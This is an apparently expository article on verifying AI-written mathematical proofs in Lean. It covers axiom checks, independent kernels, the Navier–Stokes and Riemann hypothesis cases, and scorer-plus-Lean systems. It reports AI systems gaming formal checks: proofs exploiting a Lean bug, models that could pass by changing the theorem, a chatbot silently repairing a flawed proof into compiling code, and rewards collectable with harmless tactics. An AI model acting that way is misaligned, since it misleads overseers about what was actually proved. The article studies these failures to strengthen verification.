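A correct formal statement can also be weaker than the claim people attach to it. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, which underpins particle physics, exists as a mathematical object. It described the result as part of one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems. After the Lean code came out, the mathematician Peter Woit argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves only a weak kind of existence. The official description of the problem excludes that kind unless the proof also establishes further properties. If Woit is right, the announcement was misleading even if the Lean proof has no errors.

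### From a formal proof to a verdict

Another of Bastounis and colleagues' examples is the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. One way to prove it in Lean is:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem cubic_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) ^ 2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
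```

The `have` line factors the polynomial, and `rw` puts the factored form into the goal. The last line uses the facts that a square is never negative and that x + 1 isn't negative when x ≥ −1.

Longer proofs need a plan. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes "blueprints", which map every formalized statement in a proof and how the statements depend on one another. Volunteers formalizing the prime number theorem could use a blueprint to find one goal to work on at the weekend. A blueprint can also make step 7 easier by letting readers compare the prose with the Lean code one lemma at a time.

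Once the file compiles, the command `#print axioms cubic_nonneg` lists the axioms that the proof depends on. Most Mathlib proofs use at most three:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: related elements belong to the same equivalence class.
- `Classical.choice`: it is possible to choose an element from any nonempty type.

In the list, `sorryAx` marks a gap, and any other axiom is something the author has assumed. Rute can imagine a good reason to add an axiom, such as isolating an important earlier result that is too hard to formalize, but he thinks each added axiom "makes the proof twice as hard to trust".

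In 2025 a Lean user noticed that some of the proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover V2, a model that writes Lean proofs, were invalid. The proofs relied on a bug in an old version of Lean that sometimes closed a goal with `sorry` and gave no warning. Listing the axioms would have revealed the gap. When Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026) tested models for *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, they rejected any output that contained `sorry` or an equivalent, and they attached each model's proof to the original statement so that a model couldn't pass by changing the theorem.

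A program called Comparator automates much of this. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user supplies a trusted file with the statement, another file with the proof, and a list of permitted axioms. Comparator can also run nanoda, a second kernel written in the programming language Rust. Lean's own kernel has had bugs, including one that Mario Carneiro found in May 2025 while developing lean4lean, another independent checker. Lean's developers have since fixed it.

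de Moura (2025), who created Lean, points out that users don't have to trust its checker, because they can export a proof and run external ones. A bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another written in a different language, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes. If a proof passes all of these checks, there is very little room for doubt that the formal statement is a theorem.

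### Reading a failure

A failed check is harder to interpret, because it can have at least four causes:

| Cause | What happens | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A step relies on something false or unproved | Look for a counterexample, or try to prove the negation |
| Translation | The Lean statement or step differs from the prose | Compare the goal that Lean displays with the original sentence |
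| Library | Mathlib lacks a result that the prose takes for granted | Assume the result temporarily and see whether the rest compiles |
| Effort | The prover gives up, or Lean reaches a time or step limit | Allow more attempts or a higher limit, or use another prover |

Success in Klingner and colleagues' tests depended heavily on the effort spent on each theorem. They gave 14 models 50 competition problems from the miniF2F collection and 50 theorems from miniCTX, which also requires working with newly introduced definitions and lemmas. Each model could make up to 32 attempts at a theorem, either independently or in sequence, with Lean's error messages from the previous attempt provided each time.

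On miniCTX, Claude Opus 4.7 proved 64% of the theorems with independent attempts and 86% with error messages. Gemini 3 Flash scored 24 points lower with error messages than with independent attempts. The theorems were the same in both conditions, so their truth can't explain these differences.

Over half of the errors were misused tactics, invalid syntax, unfinished goals or failures to produce a complete proof. The models also cited lemmas with plausible names that don't exist in Mathlib. One model's failure to prove a theorem is therefore weak evidence that the theorem is false. The audit of LeanPRM's failed steps also found that many were sound.

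The library matters most in subjects that few people have formalized. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that algebraic geometry was until recently a "black hole" in formalized mathematics. In 2026 the startup Axiom Math announced that its AI agents had translated the Stacks Project, a standard reference work of about 7,654 pages, into roughly 16 million lines of Lean. Without such a library, anyone formalizing a new proof in the subject must first formalize the results it cites, and the attempt can fail before it reaches the new mathematics.

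### When the translation repairs the proof

The Lean proof of the cubic inequality is correct, but the prose proof that Bastounis and colleagues gave to ChatGPT is wrong. It claimed that the polynomial equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², with −1 as a double root and 1 as a single root, and that both factors are nonnegative for x ≥ −1. Both claims are false. At x = 0, for example, the polynomial is 1 but the product is −1.

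The researchers asked the chatbot, running GPT-6 Astra, to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It worked out the right multiplicities and returned a correct proof. A user who checked only that the code compiled could easily conclude that the original argument was right.

A translation can also replace a correct argument with a different one. One example is a proof that the trace of A², the sum of its diagonal entries, is never negative for a real symmetric matrix A. The prose proof changes the basis to make A diagonal and gets the sum of the squares of the eigenvalues. The chatbot's Lean proof skips the change of basis and uses the symmetry of A to get the sum of the squares of all its entries. Both proofs are correct, but Lean has not checked the change of basis in the prose proof.

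Bastounis and colleagues trace the problem to the revision loop in these systems. The model revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it, and no step checks whether the reasoning still matches the prose. If the prose proof is wrong, a faithful translation can't compile, so the loop can succeed only with an unfaithful one.

One remedy is to fix the intermediate claims as well as the theorem. A faithful translation of the flawed proof would have to contain this line:

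```lean
have h : x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) * (x + 1) ^ 2 := by ring
```

Since the equation is false, `ring` can't prove it, and this failure reveals the error. But someone still has to confirm that each fixed claim matches the sentence it came from, which is a lot of work for a long paper.

### The Navier–Stokes mismatch

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released Lean code and a prose paper, *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes*, which claims that such a flow can break down. The code's repository describes its contents as formalizations of the paper's results. Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the code and found places where they differ.

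Their first example is Lemma 8.6. It concerns functions F of two variables, y₁ and y₂, that repeat with period 1 in each variable and have an average of zero. The operator N takes a particular combination of the two first derivatives:

$$N = (\sqrt2-1)\,\partial_{y_1}+\partial_{y_2}.$$

N⁻¹F is the function with average zero that N turns into F. The lemma limits the size of its derivatives. Let ‖G‖ with the subscript C^r stand for the largest absolute value that G or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. The two versions are:

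$$\text{Paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le C_m\|F\|_{C^{m+4}}, \qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le K_m\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}.$$

The constants C_m and K_m don't depend on F. The paper's bound is stronger because it requires control of only four more derivatives of F than it gives for N⁻¹F, while the Lean bound requires five more.

The extra derivative comes from a different way of adding up a series. F is a sum of waves, one for each pair of integers k = (k₁, k₂). Reversing N divides each wave's coefficient by a number that can be small, which can enlarge the coefficient by a factor proportional to 1 + |k|. Taking m derivatives enlarges it by up to another (1 + |k|)^m. On the other hand, if F has s bounded derivatives, its coefficients shrink at least as fast as (1 + |k|)^(−s). Each term is therefore at most proportional to

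$$(1+|k|)^{m+1-s}.$$

The paper takes s = m + 4, which makes the exponent −3, so the sum over all pairs of integers is finite. The Lean proof uses a series with exponent −4 and therefore needs s = m + 5. A proof about smooth functions can often use one more derivative, so the final theorem may still follow. But the Lean bound doesn't imply the paper's bound, so the check doesn't cover Lemma 8.6 as written.

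The second example is a pressure estimate used to show that two solutions are the same. The paper bounds an integral using only B_R, which measures the difference between the solutions' velocities in a region of size R. The Lean bound also uses A_R, which measures the gradient of that difference. Removing A_R from the Lean bound would require bounding A_R in terms of B_R, but the paper's inequality bounds B_R in terms of A_R.

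The arguments differ too. The paper relies on a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, while the Lean proof combines an easier case of that theorem with another inequality. Avoiding the full theorem may have saved work in Lean.

Bastounis and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to help document both mismatches. Each time, they named a lemma or bound, told the model they were concerned about a faulty translation, and asked for discrepancies. It answered in about three minutes. The prompts were leading, but a reader can verify the replies by comparing the formulas, as the researchers did. If the model had found no discrepancy, its reply would not have given them a specific difference to check.

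The researchers say they make no claim about whether OpenAI's prose proof is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem.

These positions are compatible because the code can establish the theorem while the paper contains a different argument that experts still have to read. However, a repository described as formalizing the paper's results could easily lead readers to think that Lean had checked Lemma 8.6. Two examples from a paper of more than 120 pages don't show how common such mismatches are.

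### Can a translator always be faithful?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of autoformalization. It generalizes the earlier example of the smallest n for which x + y = n has no solution. List all polynomials with integer coefficients in n and k other variables, where k is at least 9, and call them p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on. For the polynomial numbered e, a textbook defines n_e as the smallest n for which p_e(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The definition is meaningful only if

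$$\exists n\;\forall x_1,\dots,x_k:\; p_e(n,x_1,\dots,x_k)\neq 0.$$

The researchers require a faithful translator to refuse the text if n_e doesn't exist. They prove that no algorithm can decide this correctly for every e, even with an oracle for the halting problem. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program ever stops, and no algorithm can solve it in general.

The obvious method is to try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. For each n, a program can search for a solution and stop if it finds one, so the oracle can determine whether a solution exists. This method will find a suitable n if there is one, but otherwise it will search forever. The proof rules out cleverer methods by showing that any method for deciding whether n_e exists would also decide whether a given program runs forever on at least one input, which is known to be impossible even with the oracle.

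Adding more alternations of "there exists" and "for all" produces problems at every level of an infinite hierarchy of difficulty. The researchers therefore claim that faithful autoformalization is harder than any computational problem, by which they mean any problem at a finite level of that hierarchy.

The theorem applies to a translator that must always either translate the text or declare it untranslatable. It does not apply to one that may answer "I don't know", or to one that requires a proof that n_e exists, as a definition with `Nat.find` would. Anyone who submits a proof for checking should already have shown that the objects in it exist, so the translator only has to translate that argument. Human referees could not decide the question for every polynomial either, but they can ask an author to justify a definition.

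The theorem rules out a translator that is always faithful and never declines to answer. It is a worst-case result, so it also doesn't show how often the hard cases occur. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, yet programmers routinely prove that particular programs do. The mistranslations that Bastounis and colleagues found in practice have a simpler explanation. The cubic polynomial and the quantities in Lemma 8.6 are well defined, but the formal argument could differ from the prose because Lean accepted it without checking that the two matched.

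### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, except the zeros at the negative even integers. The function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with the company's model Claude.

According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), the proof consists of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Alpöge also posted a four-page note, but Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper. Step 7 did not apply because there was no prose proof to compare with the code.

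The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared the next day and certified both the statement and the proof as correct. The Mathlib Initiative and the Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed it.

Nobody had to write a new formal statement, because Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published one in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year earlier, as part of their work on Mathlib. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. The statement excludes the point s = 1, where the zeta function has no finite value but Lean assigns it one. In the forum discussion that Rute started in December 2025, Elliot Glazer considered the statement thoroughly scrutinized and imagined a website where anyone could paste in a proof of it.

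To confirm that Alpöge's theorem was the same, the communities wrote a file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a comparison function in another tool, con-leche, found an exact match. A later Hindustan Times article seems to have overlooked this work, since it says nobody outside Alpöge's team had reported checking the statement.

Dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same raw export of the proof. The independent checkers read this export instead of the source files, because compiling Lean source also runs code. Tactics are programs, and an author can add other programs that interfere with the result. In 2023 a Lean user demonstrated the risk by constructing a "proof" of a false statement, and the list of axioms did not reveal the problem. The export contains only definitions and fully detailed proofs in Lean's core language, with nothing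 to execute. This precaution was sensible because no person could realistically read the 17 million lines.

Several checkers accepted the proof:

| Checker | What it adds | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | The standard check | Accepted |
| nanoda | A separate kernel written in Rust | Accepted in about 28 minutes |
| con-leche | A formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming set theory | Accepted in about 3 minutes |
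| con-ron | The same kind of guarantee | Accepted |
| lean4lean | A separate kernel written in Lean | Accepted all 175,187 files |

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported the times and the lean4lean result in a published log of his checks. Five files initially failed because they reached lean4lean's step limit, not because of a mathematical error, and passed when he raised the limit. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

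The accounts disagree on whether the official kernel had finished checking the export by November 21. The joint statement of that date lists the kernel among the programs that had checked it. But according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT, Sutherland's log showed the kernel's recheck of the full export still running on November 22. Someone else may have completed the kernel check earlier. Either way, nanoda and con-leche had already accepted the full export.

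Understanding AI, a newsletter, is nearly right to conclude that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs at the same time, but it leaves out errors that would affect every checker, such as a wrong statement or a flaw in Lean's logic. The vetting of the statement makes a wrong statement unlikely. Sutherland also tested whether other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis could be proved from it in Lean. The formal proofs about con-leche and con-ron address the possibility of a flaw in Lean's logic, although they assume that set theory is sound.

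*Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an article on the site Techno-Science, reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions soon afterward, on November 25. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable. The other has about 76,000, less than half a percent of the original length. By the next day, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had checked the 76,000-line version with several programs, none of which found an error.

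The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided by early December whether to award Alpöge the prize, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

None of these checks explains why the hypothesis is true. Alpöge admitted that he wasn't an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". He later called the code "full of garbage", though it compiles. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct, but said that mathematicians had really wanted to know why the hypothesis was true. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago wrote that having a proof is now clearly different from understanding it.

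Rubinstein has begun writing a prose account with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The second version has 265 pages, and several intermediate results still lack a readable proof. Lean's check doesn't cover this account. Bastounis and colleagues point out that translating a formal proof back into prose raises the same question of faithfulness as translating prose into a formal proof. Rubinstein's text could explain a sound Lean proof incorrectly, so experts have to read it as they would any other paper.

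### Models that judge the translation

The check of the Riemann hypothesis didn't need a learned judge, because a trusted Lean statement already existed. Most mathematics lacks one. Someone translating a textbook must decide whether the Lean version matches the source for thousands of definitions and theorems, and may be tempted to leave this to a model. If they do, the final result again depends on a learned scorer, even if Lean's kernel has checked every proof.

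In 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 45,000 Lean declarations. It checked whether the translations were faithful, but mainly with other models. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who then read parts of the result. Jack McCarthy examined a book for which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements had been formalized, and he couldn't find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the results proved in an algebraic geometry book, about 60% of the total, were exactly those already in Mathlib.

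If McCarthy is right, the precision of acceptance for that book was zero. His and Nugent's comments concern individual books and don't give an error rate for the whole project or for newer judges. One newer judge, GPT-6 Astra, found the extra derivative in the Navier–Stokes code, but the researchers had told it which lemma to examine.

*VeriBench* (2026), a benchmark for translating programs into Lean, shows a similar gap outside mathematics. Models produced files that typechecked, but the files' estimated equivalence to the original programs never exceeded 0.156.

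Anyone who relies on a learned judge of translations should measure its error rates on expert-labelled examples, just as they should for a scorer of proofs. The unfaithful examples should include translations that compile but are slightly wrong, such as statements with a missing hypothesis, two quantifiers in the wrong order or a misleading default value.

Even a fairly accurate judge may not be good enough, because theorems depend on many definitions. Suppose a theorem uses ten definitions and each accepted definition has a 95% chance of being faithful. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are faithful is about 60%.

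Lean can sometimes compare two formal statements. If two models translate the same sentence separately, a proof that their versions are equivalent is some evidence that neither made an isolated mistake. Both may still have misread the sentence in the same way.

This method can also count statements with different meanings as equivalent, because any two true statements imply each other. Bastounis and colleagues mention the statements that there are infinitely many odd numbers and that there are infinitely many primes. These mean different things, but Lean would accept a proof of their equivalence that simply proves each one separately. A useful comparison must therefore restrict the proof, for example by allowing it only to unfold definitions and rearrange terms. Comparator avoids the problem by requiring the proved theorem to match the trusted statement exactly, but that works only when someone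 has already written a statement worth trusting.

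## Combining scores with formal checks

Translating a whole proof faithfully into Lean takes a lot of work and often fails. A plausibility score is easy to compute for any proof, but it doesn't guarantee that the proof is correct. Several systems combine scores with Lean checks, either by using Lean to check only part of the work or by using a scorer to select what to check. How much a combined verdict establishes depends on which part Lean checked.

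### Checking single steps of a prose solution

A single step is much easier to translate than a whole proof. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, use this to choose the best of five solutions to a problem. Their system works in five stages:

1. A language model splits each solution into steps.
2. For each step, GPT-4o either writes a Lean theorem that would support the step or decides that the step needs no check. It gets up to three attempts to write a theorem that compiles.
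3. A prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, makes up to 16 attempts to prove the theorem.
4. The step receives one of four labels: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or translated but not proved.
5. A tiny neural network reads the sequence of labels and gives the solution a score between 0 and 1. The system multiplies this score, with a weight, by the score from a process reward model.

The network receives only the labels, not the mathematics. It learned from about 2,000 solutions which sequences of labels tend to occur with a correct final answer.

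In one published example, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the step to be checked is that the original price was $36. The Lean theorem assumes that s = 14.40 and s = 0.4p, where s is the sale price and p is the original price, and concludes that p = 36. Lean checks the algebra, but the equation s = 0.4p is the translator's interpretation of "60% off". If a solution mistakenly treated the sale price as 60% of the original price, the translator could copy the mistake into the premises as s = 0.6p, and Lean would accept a proof that the original price was $24.

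Safe doesn't try to prove the negation of a step, so none of its labels means "refuted". It treats a missing proof as evidence against the solution, and the network learns how much weight to give that evidence. Liu and colleagues ran the system on 43,652 steps. It produced a valid Lean theorem for 30,809 of them and proved 25,017 of those. Of the proved steps, 56.7% came from solutions with a correct final answer, compared with 40.4% of the unproved steps.

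The rate for all the translated steps together was about 53.6%. Learning that one step has a proof therefore multiplies the odds of a right answer by only about 1.13, while learning that the prover failed multiplies them by about 0.59. A proved step is weak evidence partly because the solution can still go wrong at any other step, and partly because some of the theorems don't match their steps. GPT-4o-mini judged 81% of the theorems to be a good match.

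These are the results for solutions by Llama 3.1 8B to the MATH-500 problems:

| How the system picks one solution of five | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No choice (a single solution) | 49.1% |
| Labels from Lean only | 55.1% |
| Process reward model only | 58.1% |
| Best pair of learned scorers, without Lean | 59.6% |
| Safe (labels from Lean and process reward model) | 60.0% |
| Perfect choice | 70.8% |

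Combining a learned scorer with Lean beat the best pair of learned scorers by two problems out of 500. With another model, DeepSeek-Math, the lead was 2.3 points. Lean contributed something that a second learned scorer didn't, but the gain was small, and checking a step took roughly four to eight times as many model queries as scoring it. The translator and prover date from 2024, so newer ones would probably do better.

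Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *HERMES*, move the check into the reasoning itself. The model that is solving the problem can pause and submit a step, written in English with its context. A second model translates the step into Lean, and the result has to compile. A model then translates the Lean back into English and compares it with the original. If the two versions agree, a prover tries to prove the statement and, in parallel, its negation. There are three possible results:

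| Result | What the solver does next |
|---|---|
| The prover proves the step | Builds on it |
| The prover proves the negation | Revises the step |
| Neither, or the translation failed | Continues, tries another approach, or rechecks the step itself |

HERMES can therefore distinguish refuted steps from unresolved ones. But it leaves the unresolved steps to the solver's judgement, so their only safeguard is the kind of learned assessment that the formal check was meant to replace.

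HERMES also stores each proved step and adds the three most relevant ones as hypotheses when it translates a new step. Later steps can then build on earlier ones, but they can also rely on a mistranslated step. If the hypotheses contradict each other, Lean can prove any statement from them, true or false. A system could guard against this by having the prover try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone.

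With HERMES, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 70% of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 in one attempt each, compared with 50% without it. On HARDMath2, a set of applied mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from 25.6% to 33.6%. Choosing among five solutions written without HERMES, by vote or by score, gave at most 60% on AIME 2025 and 30.8% on HARDMath2. Accuracy was highest, at 80% and 36.5%, when a learned scorer chose among five HERMES solutions.

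Much of the benefit depends on the translator. With the related model DeepSeek-V3.1, allowing four translation attempts per step instead of one raised accuracy on HARDMath2 from 16.6% to 30.3%. Even then, human reviewers judged only 80% of the AIME translations they read to be faithful. DeepSeek-V3.2 submitted about ten steps per AIME problem, and the prover proved 76% of the translated steps. If proved steps are mistranslated as often as the rest, the formal versions of one or two of the roughly eight proved steps in a typical solution don't match what the solver wrote.

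In both systems, a proved step means that the Lean statement follows from its premises. Neither system certifies the whole solution, because some steps go unchecked and no formal check confirms that the checked steps form a complete argument. Both studies also used problems with final answers, so they don't show how well step checks would detect a flawed proof of a true theorem.

### Voting on an answer and confirming it in Lean

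In training, a model writes many solutions to each problem, and checking every step of all of them would be expensive. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, make one formal check per problem instead. Their method trains a model on problems without an answer key:

1. The model writes a group of solutions to a problem.
2. A program extracts the final answers and picks the most common one.
3. A verification system translates the problem and this answer into Lean and tries to prove that the answer is right.
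4. If it succeeds, solutions with that answer earn 1 and all others earn 0.

If no proof is found, the answer may be wrong, or the translator or prover may have failed. The system can't distinguish these cases, which makes it hard to choose a reward. Rewarding the most common answer anyway would reinforce mistakes that many solutions share, while giving every solution a reward of zero would teach the model nothing.

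The fallback, called ResZero, penalizes the most common answer and ranks the rest. Let α be the share of solutions that gave the most common answer. For each other solution i, let z_i be the share of the *remaining* minority solutions that agree with it, and let z̄ be the average of these values. The reward is

$$r_i=\begin{cases}-c\alpha+c\alpha^2 & \text{for the most common answer},\\ \alpha(z_i-\bar z)+c\alpha^2 & \text{for any other answer},\end{cases}$$

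where c sets the size of the penalty. Suppose five of eight solutions answer 12, two answer 7 and one answers 9. Then α = 0.625. Each solution that answers 7 agrees with one of the two other minority solutions, so its z is 0.5. The solution that answers 9 has z = 0, and the average z̄ is 1/3. With c = 1, chosen here for illustration, the rewards are:

| Answer | Solutions | Reward for each |
|---|---|---|
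| 12 | 5 | −0.23 |
| 7 | 2 | +0.49 |
| 9 | 1 | +0.18 |

The rewards add up to zero, apart from rounding. The stronger an unconfirmed majority is, the more the fallback favors the alternatives over it.

Penalizing the most common answer when Lean can't confirm it makes sense if such answers are usually wrong, but with a weak prover they may not be. Suppose the most common answer is right on 70 of 100 problems, and Lean confirms 42 of those 70 and none of the wrong ones. The fallback then applies to the other 58 problems and penalizes the right answer on 28 of them. It also rewards minority answers that nobody has checked. The bias would be worst in subjects where Lean proofs are hard to find.

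Chen and colleagues nevertheless report that, with three models of up to 7 billion parameters, their method beat other methods that use no answer key. When each model had one attempt per problem, the method did about as well as training on the true answers.

If the translation is faithful, a successful check establishes that the answer is right, but not that the reasoning is valid. A solution that reaches the right answer through an invalid argument therefore earns the full reward. Voting also can't choose between proofs of a theorem, because they all end in the same statement. A scorer would have to pick the candidate instead, and Lean would have to check a translation of the argument itself.

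### Formal structure without a formal language

For some research mathematics, Lean's libraries lack the necessary definitions, and a formal check could take months or years. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) keep the structure of a formal proof but write everything in ordinary prose.

Their unit is the module, which consists of premises, a conclusion, and a proof of the conclusion from the premises. A dependency graph has an arrow from module A to module B if A's proof uses B's conclusion. The graph must not contain a loop, because a loop would make the argument circular. A separate diagram records which modules inherit premises from an enclosing one. For example, if a section begins with "let S be a vector space", every lemma there can use S without redefining it.

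The procedure has four steps, and the same language model carries them all out:

1. **Translation.** The model rewrites the proof as modules. It can then compare the result with the original and correct any differences.
2. **Block verification.** For each module, the model reads the premises, conclusion and proof, along with the premises and conclusions of any modules that the proof uses. It assumes that those modules are correct and decides whether the proof works. If the proof uses a lemma, it must first have established the lemma's premises.
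3. **Calibration.** The model collects the objections and applies a chosen standard, such as ignoring typos.
4. **Repetition.** The whole procedure runs k times, and the proof passes only if every run accepts it.

As in Lean, the theorem follows if every module is valid and the graph has no loops, but here a learned scorer judges each module. Splitting a proof also creates more chances for a false objection. If the scorer wrongly objects to 1% of valid modules, and these errors are independent, a correct proof with 30 modules draws no objection only 74% of the time. The calibration step can remove some of these false objections, but it may also remove valid ones.

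Barkallah and colleagues give an example from Problem 6 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem concerns functions P on the rational numbers that satisfy a certain equation. Let S be the set of all values of P(a) + P(−a). The task is to show that S never has more than two elements and that two is possible. Two of the modules in the attempted proof are:

- **Lemma 4.2.** If d is in S and d ≠ 0, then −d is not in S.
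- **Lemma 5.1.** S has at most one nonzero element.

The proof of Lemma 5.1 begins by claiming that Lemma 4.2 implies all nonzero elements of S have the same sign. This doesn't follow, because a set containing 2 and −3 has elements of both signs and still satisfies Lemma 4.2 as long as it contains neither −2 nor 3. The block verifier found this counterexample and gave the module a score of 0. The four propositions before it had each scored 7.

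Lemma 5.1 is true, because S always contains 0 and never has more than two elements. If a system translated only the lemma's statement into Lean, a strong prover could find a different proof, and the system would miss the flaw in the original one. The claim about signs is also true, so an attempt to prove its negation from the full problem would fail. To find the error, a verifier has to check whether the claim follows from Lemma 4.2, and the module makes that check explicit.

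The researchers compared their modular method with a plain judge that reads the whole proof at once, using GPT-5.4 mini for both. On the olympiad-level solutions in Hard2Verify, both found about 90% of the incorrect steps in eight runs, but the modular method wrongly flagged about 40% fewer steps per proof. It also accepted fewer of the incorrect proofs, though its rejections weren't consistently more reliable than the plain judge's.

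Their second test used research papers. They searched the mathematics papers posted to the preprint server arXiv in the first seven months of 2025 for revision notes that mention a mistake in a particular lemma or theorem. They found 35 papers with 40 known errors. In one case, the author wrote that the proof of Lemma 5 was wrong and that he no longer knew whether the main result was true. In another, the correction left the main results unchanged.

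Even with eight runs, both methods missed about half of the known errors. The modular method missed somewhat fewer and raised fewer objections that matched no known error, but both raised several such objections per paper. Some of the unmatched objections may be right, since the labels include only errors that the authors disclosed. A match means only that the verifier named the right lemma or theorem, so its reason could still be wrong.

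These figures show that a referee can't rely on either method to point out the error in a paper. They don't give a false acceptance rate, because a verifier that raises several objections per paper will reject nearly every paper in the set, often for the wrong reasons. Since every paper in the set contains an error, the test also can't show how many correct papers the verifier would reject.

This procedure's verdict is still a plausibility score. Barkallah and colleagues say they give up the guarantee of correctness to cover mathematics that formal libraries can't yet express. The model can also repair a flawed step while rewriting it. A translator into Lean can do the same, but this procedure doesn't produce a formal proof even of the repaired version.

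### Learned scores inside a formal prover

Scores are much safer when a system uses them to search for a proof written in Lean. The prover writes formal tactics, a learned scorer selects which attempts to pursue, and the kernel checks the finished proof. Ji and colleagues designed their scorer, Leibniz, for this role. It grades each proposed step separately for soundness, fit with the current goal, and clarity. The grade for fit matters because a true statement can be useless for the current goal. They say the score can set priorities before a computationally demanding check but isn't meant to replace the check.

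In the search example from the section on selecting proofs, the first accepted proof was incorrect eleven times out of twelve. If the attempts are Lean proofs and the kernel checks each one that the scorer accepts, the kernel rejects the incorrect ones and the search continues. The scorer's false acceptances then add about eleven kernel checks for each correct proof.

False rejections can do more harm. Suppose a proof needs five tactics and the prover has ten candidates at each step, only one of which works. If a scorer keeps the best two candidates each time, the number of possible sequences falls from 100,000 to 32. But if the scorer has a 90% chance of keeping the right tactic at each step, the chance that the correct sequence is among the 32 is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Otherwise the search fails or has to restart with more candidates, which wastes time but doesn't cause a false theorem to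 be accepted.

The final formal check protects against wrong scores only if it uses the original statement and rejects proofs with gaps or added axioms. If the scorer can also choose or change the statement, a wrong score can lead to a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

A bad scorer can still make a search very inefficient. In a second test on the pairs of Lean proofs described in the first section, Ulusan and colleagues showed models each pair in both orders and counted a success only if the model chose the correct proof both times. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 59.8% of pairs. It had also written the errors or misleading comments in the incorrect proofs, so its result may not hold for errors from other sources.

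The best model trained specifically to write Lean proofs got both answers right on 24.4% of pairs, about what random guessing would achieve. Ulusan and colleagues explain that these models learn to produce correct proofs but not to recognise incorrect ones. A model that is good at writing proofs may therefore not be good at ranking its own attempts.

Lean can also give feedback on individual steps, without a learned scorer. *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving* (2025) reports that checking each step with Lean made a prover more accurate and more efficient. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) turns this feedback into a reward for each tactic. If the proof passes, every tactic scores 1. If it fails, the tactics before the first error get a fixed score, d₁, and the rest get another, d₂.

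The method subtracts the share of attempts at the theorem that passed from each tactic's score, then adds the result to the usual reward for the whole proof. Suppose, for example, that two of eight attempts pass, d₁ = 0.5 and d₂ = 0. Tactics in a successful proof get an extra 0.75. In a failed proof, those before the first error get 0.25 and the rest get −0.25. An attempt that fails at its last step therefore gets a higher reward than one that fails at its first.

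These rewards measure only whether Lean accepts a tactic, not whether the tactic helps. One attempt in the section on training scorers wrongly chose n = 1, and Lean didn't report an error until two steps later, so this method would give partial credit to the choice that ruined the proof. A model could also learn to collect credit with harmless tactics that don't advance the proof. Either problem would slow training, but neither would make the kernel accept a false theorem.

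Kim and Yun's gains are modest. With 64 attempts per problem, their training raised the success rate of one prover, STP-Lean, from 56.7% to 59.2% on the competition problems of miniF2F. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate theorems, the rate went from 19.1% to 19.0%. These figures compare the prover before and after training, so they include any gain from the ordinary reward for complete proofs. Kim and Yun also report that rewards for tactics beat the ordinary reward alone in most settings.

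### Auditing a scorer with formal checks

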